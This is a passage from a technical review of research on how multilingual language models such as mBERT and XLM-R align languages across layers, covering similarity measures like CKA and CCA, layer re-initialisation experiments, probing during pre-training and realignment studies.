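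Accuracy fell again in the last few layers. *XTREME* (2020), a benchmark for cross-lingual transfer, also averaged mBERT's token vectors and located the peak more exactly, at about Layers 6 to 8 of 12, on another translation-finding task. Pires and colleagues suggest that the lower layers hold more information about individual tokens, which differ between languages, and that the top layers need language-specific information to predict the missing word. The second suggestion fits the token reconstruction that Voita and her co-authors found in models of this type. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) found that the lower layers were also worse at matching individual words, which is hard to explain if shared vocabulary is what aligns the languages.

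Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, measured how much the shift contributes to the difference between languages. They searched for translations among 3,000 sentences in six languages. At the best layer for each method, accuracy averaged over all 30 language pairs was 78% with the original vectors and 84% after subtracting each language's average vector. It rose to 98% when they used a small set of translations to learn a linear map from each language's space into the English one. So part of the difference between languages is a constant shift, and a linear map can correct most of the rest.

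Retrieval is a fairly easy test, though, because the right sentence only has to be closer than thousands of unrelated ones. Libovický and colleagues also tried to judge machine translations by the distance between a sentence and its translation. Even after they applied a learned map, this distance correlated at only 0.16 with the amount of correction the translation needed. The shared representation seems to capture roughly what a sentence is about, but not the finer differences in meaning that separate a good translation from a poor one.

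### Separating language from content

A constant offset suggests that a hidden state has two parts, one for the language and one for the content. In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) looked for the language part using the removal method later used in amnesic probing, with classifiers trained to identify the language. They applied it to both the last layer's hidden states and the word vectors in the output layer, then looked at which words mBERT predicted for tokens in English sentences. The share of English words among the top ten predictions fell from 78% to 41%, while the predictions stayed almost as close in meaning to the original token. For "mother", the new candidates included the Russian and Greek words for mother. The language part is therefore at least partly separable, even though Wu and Dredze found that the language can be identified from every layer.

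Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, asked the same question about grammar. Their probe is a linear map trained to make the squared distance between two words' vectors match the number of links between them in the sentence's parse tree. It worked best on layers 7 and 8, close to the layers where translation retrieval peaks. Averaged over 11 languages, probes trained and tested on the same language placed 77% of the links correctly. Probes trained on the ten other languages placed 70%, while probes on an mBERT with random Transformer layers placed 53%. Some of the shared structure holds across differences in word order. Probes trained on languages that put the adjective before the noun, as in "black dog", did as well on French adjectives that follow the noun, as in "chien noir", as on French adjectives that precede it.

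### "BERT is not an interlingua"

*BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion. An interlingua is a representation of meaning that is the same whatever language a sentence is in. Singh, McCann and colleagues expected that if mBERT had one, its representations of translations would become more alike from layer to layer, as details specific to each language dropped out. They found that the representations became less alike.

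Singh and colleagues took their data from XNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference in 15 languages. They used 14 of these languages and added 14 more with Google Translate. Each of the 15,000 inputs was a pair of sentences preceded by the start token that BERT adds to every input. They looked only at the hidden state of this token, because BERT's next-sentence task and most sentence classifiers use its last-layer state to make their predictions.

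Singh and colleagues compared languages with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA takes two sets of vectors for the same items, here the English inputs and their French translations. It finds a direction in each set such that the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The projection-weighted version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original vectors.

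Similarity was highest in the lowest layers, declined steadily with depth and jumped at the last layer. Fine-tuning on XNLI did not change the decline. Singh and colleagues attribute the jump to the classifier on top, which has only three possible answers. That explanation can't apply to the model before fine-tuning, which has no such classifier. The next-sentence task, which has two possible answers, might have a similar effect there.

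Singh and colleagues also grouped the 28 languages by similarity. From Layer 6 upwards, the resulting tree came close to linguists' family tree. Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek formed one group, although they don't all use the same script. Singh and colleagues concluded that mBERT divides its space by language more finely in deeper layers. But the tree doesn't rule out a shared space. French and Spanish can be closer to each other than to Finnish even if mBERT represents a sentence in broadly the same way in all three.

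### Comparing two languages with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure used in much of the later work, helps explain why the results conflict. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It compares how the items in each set relate to one another, rather than matching directions. If "The black dog sleeps" lies close to "The cat sleeps" and far from "Prices rose in May" in English, the French translations should show the same pattern.

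Let X be a table with one row per English sentence and one column for each number in the hidden state, and let Y be the same table for the translations, in the same order. Each column must first be centred by subtracting its average. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

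Here is an invented example with three sentences and hidden states of two numbers each. I rotate the English vectors by 90 degrees and then add (5, 1) to each to get the French vectors.

| Sentence | English | French | English, centred | French, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 2) | (3, 8) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| B | (3, 3) | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| C | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

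The rows of YᵀX are (−1, −2) and (14, 1), and the squares of their entries add up to 1 + 4 + 196 + 1 = 202. The rows of XᵀX are (14, 1) and (1, 2), and those of YᵀY are (2, −1) and (−1, 14), so both matrices have a norm of √202. The score is 202 / (√202 × √202) = 1, so neither the rotation nor the added constant affects it.

Now suppose we swap the French translations of A and B. The rows of YᵀX become (−5, −1) and (−2, 5). The squares of their entries sum to 55, so the score drops to 55/202, or about 0.27. Without centring, the correct pairing would score 0.97 and the wrong one 0.71, because the two sets' average vectors would dominate the result.

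A CKA score of 1 does not mean that a task learned in one language will work in the other. A classifier trained on the English vectors might learn to recognise sentence A by a first number above 5, but no French vector has a first number that high, so the classifier would miss the French translation. The search used by Pires and colleagues would also fail, because after the shift it would match only one of the three English sentences to its translation, which is no better than guessing. CKA shows whether two languages arrange their sentences in the same pattern. Retrieval after a shift also requires the two patterns to have the same orientation, which matters more for transfer.

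CCA is insensitive to more differences between spaces than CKA is. In its basic form, stretching either space in some directions and squeezing it in others doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property becomes useless once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items. This doesn't explain the problem in Singh and colleagues' study, which had 15,000 items and 768 dimensions.

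### Why the measurements disagreed

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced the conflict to a combination of two choices: how to represent a sentence and how to measure similarity. For each of five languages, they compared 10,000 English sentences with their translations, using either the start token or the average over all tokens to represent each sentence, and tested three similarity measures. Similarity declined with depth only when they combined the start token with projection-weighted CCA. Changing either choice made the languages converge instead.

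The start token represents a sentence poorly in the lower layers. At Layer 0 its vector is identical for every input in every language, because it is always the same token in the same position. It takes in information about the sentence only gradually, through attention. Del and Fishel found that in Layers 0 to 4 the start tokens of two unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, as did those of two translations. When they used this token to search for translations among 10,000 candidates, accuracy in those layers was close to zero. The high similarity that Singh and colleagues measured there is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning, and a decline from that level isn't evidence that the representations of different languages diverge.

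Averaging over the tokens makes retrieval far more accurate, which is a reason to prefer it regardless of which conclusion one favours. Del and Fishel used the averaged vectors to compute CKA for all 378 pairs of 28 languages. Most of the languages shared a space in mBERT's middle layers, but Hindi and Urdu, and possibly Swahili and Thai, stood apart.

### Which layers the languages have to share

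Conneau and colleagues also changed the model before pre-training to find out what produces the alignment. They trained eight-layer bilingual Transformers on English plus French, Russian or Chinese. In some versions, each language had its own embeddings or lower layers, and the two languages shared only the layers above. They then fine-tuned the shared layers on English and tested on the other language. The table gives averages over the three target languages. The parsing score is the percentage of words attached to the right word with the right label.

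| Separate for each language | Inference (accuracy) | Entities (F1) | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.2 | 68.1 | 52.9 |
| Embeddings | 65.7 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| Layers 1–3 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| Layers 1–6 | 47.6 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Embeddings and Layers 1–3 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 48.6 |
| Embeddings and Layers 1–6 | 40.6 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Transfer still works fairly well when the languages have separate embeddings and three separate layers, and so share no weights before Layer 4, but it mostly fails with six separate layers. Conneau and colleagues describe the last row as random performance, which is accurate for Chinese, at 34.4% on inference, but not for French, at 51.6%. Some of the loss may also come from fine-tuning, because they froze the separate layers, which left only two Transformer layers to learn the task in the versions with six separate layers.

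Languages can resemble each other even without shared weights. Conneau and colleagues trained a separate model for each language and compared the models' hidden states for translated sentences using CKA. As a lower bound, they also compared the English model with an untrained one. These are some of the scores for English and French:

| Layer | One bilingual model | Two monolingual models | English model and untrained model |
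|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Given the untrained model's scores, a CKA of 0.5 is weak evidence of similarity. Still, the lower layers of the two monolingual models are nearly as similar as those of the bilingual one. With a rotation learned from 10,000 translated sentences, retrieval between separately trained models worked surprisingly well. This extends what Mikolov and his colleagues found for single words in 2013, and it means joint training has to do less to align the languages.

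At Layer 7 the two monolingual models are barely more alike than a trained model and an untrained one. The difference between the languages isn't the main reason, since two English models that started from different random weights scored only 0.24 at this layer on sentences and their paraphrases. The upper layers seem to arrange their representations differently in each training run, so two languages share an arrangement there only if they are trained in the same run.

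### Shared upper layers and replaceable ones

Conneau and colleagues state in their abstract that transfer requires only some shared parameters in the top layers. A year later, Muller and colleagues reported that mBERT's upper layers matter little for transfer, because re-initialising them barely reduces performance. The two claims concern different stages of training, so they don't contradict each other.

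Re-initialising a layer erases what it learned in pre-training, but English and French still share its new weights. If the layers below already give the two languages similar vectors, an upper layer trained only on English will receive similar input when the sentence is French. Muller and colleagues therefore tested whether transfer depends on what the upper layers learned in pre-training, but not whether it depends on the languages sharing those layers.

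Sharing the upper layers may matter earlier in training, by causing the layers below to align. When the same upper layers must fill gaps in both English and French text, the model can predict better if its lower layers represent the two languages similarly. Conneau and colleagues similarly suggest that aligning texts with similar meanings lets a model use its limited capacity for both languages at once. If so, the shared upper layers would be necessary to create the alignment but replaceable afterwards.

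The 2020 experiment doesn't establish this, because its models always shared the top layers. Conneau and colleagues separated layers only from the bottom up, since the task layer needs a common input. The biggest drop came when they separated Layers 4 to 6 as well as 1 to 3, which supports the importance of the eight-layer model's middle layers at least as much as that of its top layers. A direct test would pre-train a model with shared lower layers and separate upper ones, then replace the upper ones with new shared layers before fine-tuning. If transfer still worked, the upper layers wouldn't need to be shared in pre-training either.

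## 2021: the experiment behind the phrase "first align, then predict"

Even if a model's hidden states for English and French are similar, its performance on French may not depend on that similarity. To test whether it does, Muller and colleagues erased what some of mBERT's layers had learned in pre-training, fine-tuned the model in one language, and measured how much worse it performed in that language and in others. Erasing the lowest layers hurt performance slightly in the fine-tuning language and a lot in the others, while erasing the top layers made little difference in most languages.

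### Erasing layers before fine-tuning

The procedure, which they call RANDOM-INIT, has four steps:

1. Replace the pre-trained weights of the chosen layers with random ones.
2. Fine-tune the whole model, including the new weights, on labelled sentences in one source language.
3. Test the model in the source language and in other languages.
4. Compare its scores with those of an intact mBERT after the same kind of fine-tuning.

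Fine-tuning can retrain the erased layers for the task, but only with data from the source language. If a layer only helped to find the subject of a sentence, labelled English sentences should let it recover, and French results should recover too. If pre-training taught the layer to represent "dog" and "chien" alike, English sentences can't teach it that again, so French results should fall much more than English ones.

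The source languages were English, Russian and Arabic. The test covered these three and 14 others, including French, Turkish, Hindi and Chinese, so each source language had 16 targets. The tasks were dependency parsing, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. For parsing and tagging, the test sentences in the different languages were translations of each other. The named entity data came from Wikipedia and differed from language to language.

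Each score is the average of five runs with different random seeds. Muller and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on source-language data, separately for intact and altered models, so the altered models didn't have to use settings that suited the intact one.

### The first two layers and the last two

The table shows results after fine-tuning on English. The first row gives the intact model's scores, and each row below gives the change in points when two layers start from random weights.

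| Random layers | Parsing, English | Parsing, others | Tagging, English | Tagging, others | Entities, English | Entities, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.98 | 53.23 | 96.51 | 79.37 | 83.30 | 64.17 |
| 1–2 | −0.96 | −15.77 | −0.30 | −8.94 | −2.66 | −8.28 |
| 3–4 | −0.66 | −6.51 | −0.25 | −2.49 | −2.14 | −5.09 |
| 5–6 | −0.93 | −3.39 | −0.40 | −1.66 | −1.43 | −3.07 |
| 7–8 | −0.55 | −1.47 | 0.00 | −0.88 | −0.63 | −0.79 |
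| 9–10 | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| 11–12 | −0.09 | +1.00 | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

In parsing, the intact model attaches 88.98% of English words correctly, and an average of 53.23% in the other languages. Re-initialising Layers 1 and 2 lowers the English score by only 0.96 points, but it lowers the average for the other languages by 15.77 points, nearly 30% of the original score. Re-initialising Layers 11 and 12 instead lowers the English score by 0.09 points and raises the average for the other languages by 1.00. The per-language changes in the paper's appendix average −17.46 for Layers 1 and 2, so the reported average of −15.77 slightly understates the effect.

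The pattern is similar when the source language is Russian or Arabic. Re-initialising Layers 1 and 2 lowers a Russian entity recogniser's score by 2.08 points in Russian and 15.85 in other languages. For an Arabic entity recogniser, the losses are 2.37 and 16.10. The difference is smaller for Arabic parsing, with losses of 0.78 and 4.91 points, but that model scored only 27.97 in other languages even without re-initialisation.

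Muller and colleagues conclude that mBERT consists of a multilingual encoder that aligns the languages and, stacked on top of it, a predictor that does the task the same way in every language.

### Larger blocks and training from scratch

Re-initialising two layers leaves ten intact, and these may compensate. The paper's appendix also reports results for blocks of four layers, and for a model whose layers all start from random weights, which amounts to training from scratch on the task. These are the scores after fine-tuning on English, with slightly different baselines from those above:

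| Task and test language | Intact | 1–4 random | 5–8 random | 9–12 random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, English | 88.59 | 83.10 | 85.37 | 88.69 | 74.58 |
| Parsing, French | 68.94 | 37.29 | 61.82 | 69.26 | 3.70 |
| Tagging, English | 96.53 | 94.05 | 95.45 | 96.51 | 87.71 |
| Tagging, French | 88.25 | 62.28 | 86.37 | 88.26 | 28.96 |
| Entities, English | 83.06 | 69.08 | 79.91 | 82.27 | 56.56 |
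| Entities, French | 76.76 | 55.79 | 73.12 | 75.77 | 35.35 |

Layers 9 to 12, a third of the Transformer layers, can start from random weights with almost no loss of performance on French. This is stronger evidence than the result for Layers 11 and 12 alone, because no pre-trained layers remain above Layer 8 to compensate. Layers 5 to 8 matter somewhat, and Layers 1 to 4 matter a great deal.

The last column shows the results of training on the labelled data without pre-training. A parser trained from scratch on English attaches about three quarters of English words correctly, but its French score is close to zero. Entity recognition transfers better to French, where the model trained from scratch scores 35.35, but it scores only 7.43 in Russian and 5.49 in Arabic. A likely reason is that many names are spelled the same in English and French, so the model can recognise some of them without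 any alignment.

A small loss from re-initialising one layer doesn't show that the layer contributes little, because neighbouring layers can compensate for it. Re-initialising only Layer 1 lowers the French parsing score by 3.21 points, and re-initialising only Layer 2 lowers it by 3.73. If these effects added up, re-initialising both layers would lower the score by about 7 points, but the actual loss is 13.63. The loss grows to 25.13 points when Layer 3 is included, and to 31.65 when Layer 4 is added as well.

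### New domains in the same language

The French test sentences may come from a different kind of text than the English training sentences, and lower layers might matter for any unfamiliar input, not just a new language. To check this, Muller and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of English legal, news and Wikipedia text, then tested on French and on other kinds of English text. The table gives their parsing results.

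| Test text | Intact | 1–2 random | 3–4 random | 5–6 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, same mixture | 90.40 | −1.41 | −2.33 | −1.57 |
| English literature | 77.91 | −0.91 | −1.38 | −1.85 |
| English web text | 75.77 | −2.14 | −2.42 | −2.54 |
| English tweets | 45.90 | −1.97 | −2.75 | −2.10 |
| French translation of English test sentences | 83.25 | −5.82 | −2.69 | −2.42 |
| French Wikipedia | 71.29 | −7.86 | −4.33 | −4.64 |

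The tweets are the most useful comparison. The intact parser does much worse on them than on the translated French sentences, yet the score drops by only 1.97 points on the tweets when Layers 1 and 2 are random, compared with 5.82 on the French. The larger drop on the French therefore can't be explained by the text simply being unfamiliar.

Performance drops about as much on English web text as on the translated French when Layers 3 and 4 or Layers 5 and 6 are random. The drop is clearly larger only on the French Wikipedia text, which differs from the training text in both language and source. The translated set is also small, at 110 sentences. This experiment therefore clearly shows special importance for other languages only in the first two layers.

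### Similarity from layer to layer

The second kind of evidence comes from CKA, the similarity score that ignores rotations and constant shifts. Muller and colleagues took 1,000 sentences and their translations, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and compared the languages at every layer. In models fine-tuned for each of the three tasks, the similarity between English and Russian rose to about 78% at Layer 5 and then fell. The pre-trained model and other language pairs showed the same pattern. Re-initialising the lower layers before fine-tuning reduced the similarity.

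Similarity peaks at different layers in different models. In the eight-layer bilingual models of Conneau and colleagues, the first few layers were the most similar. Muller's team noted that their result contradicted the decline with depth that Singh and his co-authors had reported. Later work traced the disagreement to the choice of sentence vector and similarity measure.

CKA can also miss similarity that a task evidently uses. In *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, Del and Fishel (2022) pre-trained three versions of a 12-layer multilingual encoder that differed only in their normalisation steps. After fine-tuning on English inference examples, all three scored 72% in French. But in one, CKA between English and other languages was almost zero from Layer 6 upwards. Those layers could still match more than half of 10,000 English sentences with their French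 translations.

They proposed a stricter measure, average neuron-wise correlation. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 positions in a hidden state. For each position, they correlate its values on the English sentences with its values on the translations, then average the absolute correlations over all positions:

ANC = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₙ|) / n

In the earlier three-sentence example, the French vectors were the English ones rotated by 90 degrees and shifted, and CKA was 1. After centring, the first position has the values 3, −1, −2 in English and 0, −1, 1 in French, a correlation of −0.19. The second position has 0, 1, −1 in English and 3, −1, −2 in French, a correlation of 0.19. ANC is therefore only 0.19. This low score is a better guide to transfer than the CKA score, because a task layer trained on English applies a fixed weight to each position.

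The absolute value is harder to justify for this purpose. A position with exactly opposite values in the two languages would count as perfectly aligned, but a task layer trained on English would receive the wrong sign for French input. Del and Fishel argue that the next layer can reverse the sign with a negative weight, but that weight would also reverse the sign for English.

With ANC, similarity rose and then fell across the layers of all three of their encoders. They found the same pattern in XLM-R, a family of encoders trained on text in 100 languages, with up to 10.7 billion parameters, and in XGLM, a family of generative models with up to 7.5 billion. The similarity half of "first align, then predict" therefore holds in models other than mBERT. These measurements don't show which layers' pre-trained weights the larger models need for transfer.

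### The sign of the correlation

If alignment supports transfer, languages more similar to English inside mBERT should get better results from English training. Muller and colleagues averaged each language's CKA score over all layers and correlated it with what they call the cross-lingual gap. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the languages on the two measures. For the fine-tuned models, the correlations were 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for tagging and 0.47 for entities.

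As printed, these numbers contradict the paper's conclusion that transfer is better between more similar languages. The paper defines the gap as performance in the source language minus performance in the target language, which gives 88.98 − 74.04 = 14.94 points for French parsing and 88.98 − 11.99 = 76.99 for Japanese. A larger gap means worse transfer, so a positive correlation would mean that more similar languages transfer worse. The paper probably calculated the gap as target minus source, which gives −14.94 for French and −76.99 for Japanese, so that higher values mean better transfer.

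The correlations for parsing and tagging are strong. The correlation for entities is weaker and falls just short of the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, which is about 0.49 for 17 languages. The entity test sets also differ between languages, which adds noise. The correlations for the pre-trained model are similar, at 0.79, 0.82 and 0.43, so the alignment that goes with good transfer exists before fine-tuning.

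A correlation across languages can still have other causes. French shares vocabulary, word order and an alphabet with English and has a large Wikipedia, and each of these could raise both its similarity score and its parsing accuracy. Evidence that alignment itself matters has to come from interventions.

### Whether the losses locate the alignment

Re-initialising Layers 1 and 2 is an intervention that also affects the layers above them. Layers 3 to 12 learned in pre-training to process the output of the first two layers, so when those become random, every layer above receives input unlike any it received before. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, showed how much layers depend on each other by shuffling the order of English BERT's layers before fine-tuning. Shuffling kept all the pre-trained weights, but accuracy fell on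 average to not much above that of a randomly initialised network.

Fine-tuning can then repair the damage for English but not for French. The new weights learn to turn the vector for "dog" into something the layers above can use, but they never process "chien" until the test. Performance in French would therefore drop sharply even if the alignment happened elsewhere.

Suppose, for instance, that Layers 1 and 2 only combined word pieces into words, separately for each language, and that Layers 5 and 6 did the aligning. Re-initialising Layers 1 and 2 would still ruin the model's performance on French, because Layers 5 and 6 would no longer receive the French input they had learned to align. Performance on English would recover, because training on labelled English sentences would adjust every layer.

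This alternative also predicts a large loss from re-initialising Layers 5 and 6, but the loss in parsing was only 3.39 points. Neighbouring layers may have compensated, as they did when Layers 1 and 2 were re-initialised individually. However, even re-initialising all of Layers 5 to 8 lowered French parsing by only 7.12 points, compared with 31.65 for Layers 1 to 4. The results therefore suggest that most of the aligning happens in the lower layers, but do not show which layer does it. They show more directly that transfer needs the lower layers' pre-trained weights, whatever those layers do.

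One general alignment step also does not easily explain the losses for individual languages. With Layers 1 and 2 random, an English-trained parser loses 31.84 points in Czech but only 7.31 in Russian, although the two languages are related and the intact parser does about equally well in both (60.44 and 62.52). The parser loses more in each of the 11 other languages in the Latin alphabet than in any of the five in other scripts.

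One possible reason is that the new layers learn how to treat word pieces in English and then wrongly treat the same pieces in Czech that way. That can't be the whole explanation, because a tagger trained on Russian, which shares few pieces with French or Italian, loses 18.66 points in French and 21.04 in Italian. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern, but the pattern suggests that losing alignment isn't the only problem.

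### Whether the upper layers are language-agnostic

When Layers 9 to 12 are re-initialised and trained only on English, they work about as well in French as the pre-trained layers did. Muller and colleagues infer from this that the upper layers are language-agnostic. The result is good evidence that the layers below align the languages, but it doesn't show that the original upper layers treated all languages alike, since in pre-training they also had to predict words in the right language.

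A layer might also be replaceable for other reasons. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model can learn to ignore a random layer that isn't useful, because each layer adds its output to its input. The pre-trained weights may also be a poor starting point for the new task. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reported that re-initialising the top layers can improve fine-tuning, and suggested that these layers are too specialised in the pre-training objective. This could explain why parsing in other languages improved by 1.00 point when Layers 11 and 12 were re-initialised. The same explanation would apply equally to a model trained on only one language.

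The amount of labelled data matters too. Tamkin and colleagues kept the first few layers of English BERT, re-initialised the rest, and fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples of English tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. With more data, the early layers accounted for a larger share of the benefit of pre-training, with one exception among the smallest datasets. They suggest that large datasets let a model learn substitutes for its pre-trained middle and upper layers. Muller's team used full training sets, so the upper layers might be harder to replace if only a few hundred labelled sentences were available.

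The averages also hide some clear exceptions. These are the changes for an entity recogniser trained on Russian:

| Test language | Intact | 9–10 random | 11–12 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 43.86 | −4.13 | −6.01 |
| Japanese | 30.79 | −3.99 | −6.91 |
| French | 67.35 | −1.77 | +2.29 |
| Slovenian | 71.18 | +1.16 | +2.14 |
| Average of all targets | 62.13 | −1.16 | −0.06 |

For Layers 11 and 12, gains in other languages offset the losses in Chinese and Japanese, so the average change is almost zero. Losses of 6 to 7 points are unlikely to be random variation, because in comparable entity experiments with English as the source, the standard deviation between runs was typically about 0.5 points and never above 2.62.

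In tagging, the exceptions extend to lower layers. A tagger trained on Russian loses between 7.67 and 9.00 points in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish when Layers 7 and 8 are randomly re-initialised, more than when Layers 5 and 6 are. For these language pairs, layers in the upper half of the model also matter for transfer.

### Cross-lingual ability during pre-training

Probes can test for transfer at each layer without changing the model. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) trained their own copy of the 12-layer XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints during training. For each checkpoint, they trained linear probes on the frozen hidden states in one language, then tested them in others. One task was to label the grammatical relation between two given words.

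Probes trained and tested on the same language did fairly well at most layers. When the two languages differed, probes on Layers 0 to 4 often did much worse than those on the layers above, as in transfer from Japanese to English. Layers 0 to 4 held usable information about grammar in each language, so they probably represented it differently in different languages. Blevins and colleagues suggest that later layers are better aligned, as Muller and colleagues had found. This fits the idea that the lower layers carry out the alignment, since the aligned representations would then appear in the layers above. Probing also avoids the main weakness of re-initialisation, because every layer receives its normal input.

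The model learned to transfer between languages later than it learned the languages themselves. When deciding whether two words are grammatically linked, it reached 98% of its best accuracy within 20,000 training steps in every language. Transfer took an average of 115,000 steps to reach the same mark on this task and 274,000 on natural language inference, out of 1.5 million training steps in all. The number of steps varied widely between language pairs.

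During training, cross-lingual ability also moved to lower layers. Blevins and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighted by how well each layer performed. This average fell by about one layer for grammatical links and inference, and by 1.66 layers for matching words with their translations. Even at its best point in training, the last layer trailed the best result from a lower layer by an average of 7.67 points on transfer of grammatical links and 14.2 points on word matching. So which layer aligns languages best depends on how long the model has trained. The weak last layer is consistent with mBERT's drop in similarity near the top.

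### What fine-tuning does to alignment

Muller and colleagues found similar CKA curves before and after fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning preserves the alignment. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, looked at individual words instead and found that whether fine-tuning preserves the alignment depends on the task and the model.

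They test whether the vector closest to a word's own is that of its translation. For "dog" in an English sentence, they search a sample of words in context. In the weak version of the test, the sample contains only French words, so "chien" only has to be closer to "dog" than other French words are. In the strong version, the sample also contains English words, so "chien" must also be closer to "dog" than "cat" is. Two languages can pass the weak test even if their vectors occupy separate regions of the space.

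The table shows the relative change in strong alignment in mBERT's last layer after fine-tuning on English. A value of −0.90 means search accuracy fell by 90%, and +1.08 means it slightly more than doubled.

| Fine-tuning task | Arabic | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | −0.90 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.96 |
| Entities | −0.28 | −0.49 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| Inference | +5.65 | +1.08 | +1.45 | +5.85 |

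Some of the large increases start from a very low level. The losses in tagging are more surprising, because mBERT still tags 86% of French words correctly after fine-tuning on English. Gaschi and colleagues suggest that the model loses the links between languages when trained on only one, and that tagging may use features of word form that differ between languages.

There may also be a simpler reason. A tagger's last layer has to separate nouns from verbs, but not "dog" from "cat". If all nouns end up close together, the translation search fails even though every French noun is in the region the tagger labels as nouns. Tagging would then need a coarser alignment than the search measures.

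The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Gaschi and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly affected the layers nearest the output, while Muller's claim is mainly about the lower layers. CKA on averaged sentence vectors may also miss changes in the vectors of individual words.

### Alignment as a predictor of transfer

Gaschi and colleagues also repeated the correlation test with more models. They measure transfer as the relative change from English to the target language:

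transfer = (target score − English score) / English score

For French parsing in the 2021 experiment, this would give (74.04 − 88.98) / 88.98 = −0.17, and for Japanese, −0.87. Higher values mean better transfer, so a positive correlation here means that transfer improves as the other variable increases.

The experiment used four encoders (mBERT, a smaller six-layer version called distilmBERT, and two sizes of XLM-R), five target languages and five random seeds, which gives 100 data points per task. Strong alignment in the last two layers correlated with transfer at between 0.70 and 0.92. When alignment was measured in the last layer before fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.69 for weak alignment and 0.82 to 0.86 for strong alignment. So it seems to matter that translations are close in absolute terms, not just closer than other words of the same language.

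The 100 points are less informative than their number suggests, because they come from only 20 combinations of model and language. The correlations also can't show which layers are responsible for transfer. For mBERT's tagging, the correlation before fine-tuning was 0.89 at both Layer 12 and Layer 0, whose vectors don't yet contain any context. With only five languages, many layers produce the same or nearly the same ranking. Gaschi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these layer-by-layer figures, and their warning also applies to the finding by Muller's team that Layer 6 of the pre-trained mBERT had the highest correlation.

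### Improving the alignment directly

If alignment causes transfer, improving the alignment should improve the transfer. Gaschi and colleagues tested this with realignment, which is extra training on translated sentences. It pulls the vectors of matching words together and pushes the vectors of other words away. They realigned the model either before or during fine-tuning. The table shows mBERT's average scores over the five target languages.

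| | Tagging | Entities | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No realignment | 74.3 | 62.2 | 69.7 |
| Realignment before fine-tuning | 78.2 | 62.7 | 68.7 |
| Realignment during fine-tuning | 78.3 | 64.8 | 70.0 |

Only tagging shows a clear gain, and most of it comes from Arabic. With realignment during fine-tuning, Arabic accuracy rose from 51.7% to 66.5%, while French rose only from 86.0% to 86.9%. With distilmBERT, Arabic rose from 51.0% to 66.8%, higher than the 65.1% of the much larger XLM-R Large. Tagging was also the task where fine-tuning had damaged alignment most. In these cases, better alignment seems to cause better transfer, but it helps little when the languages are already well aligned.

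The source of the word pairs also mattered. For XLM-R Base, pairs from a bilingual dictionary raised average tagging accuracy from 78.8% to 79.9% when realignment came first, while pairs from automatic word-alignment tools lowered it slightly. Gaschi and colleagues suggest this may be one reason earlier realignment experiments found no consistent benefit.

More recent results are less favourable. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) aligned XLM-R Base on four language pairs, including German–English and English–Kazakh. They tried aligning whole sentences, aligning tokens, continuing to train the model to fill masked gaps, and every combination of these. They then fine-tuned on English and tested on nine other languages. Similarity between translations mostly increased in Layer 8. But when they fine-tuned the whole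 model, accuracy rose or fell by at most 4 percentage points, from 72% in tagging and 88% in classifying sentences by topic.

The effects were larger when they froze the aligned model and trained only the output layer. Sentence alignment raised topic classification accuracy by 10 to 15 points from a baseline of 72%, while token alignment alone lowered it by 6 to 20 points. So alignment can help a lot when the task layer has to use the hidden states as they are. But even the best of these frozen models were only about as accurate as models given ordinary fine-tuning without extra alignment.

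To explain the weak effects, Veitsman and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which each training objective would change the model's weights. If the gradients for alignment and for a task point the same way, a step that improves one should also improve the other. For topic classification, the two gradients generally pointed in partly similar directions. For tagging, they were often close to perpendicular or somewhat opposed, so aligning the languages did little for tagging or worked against it.

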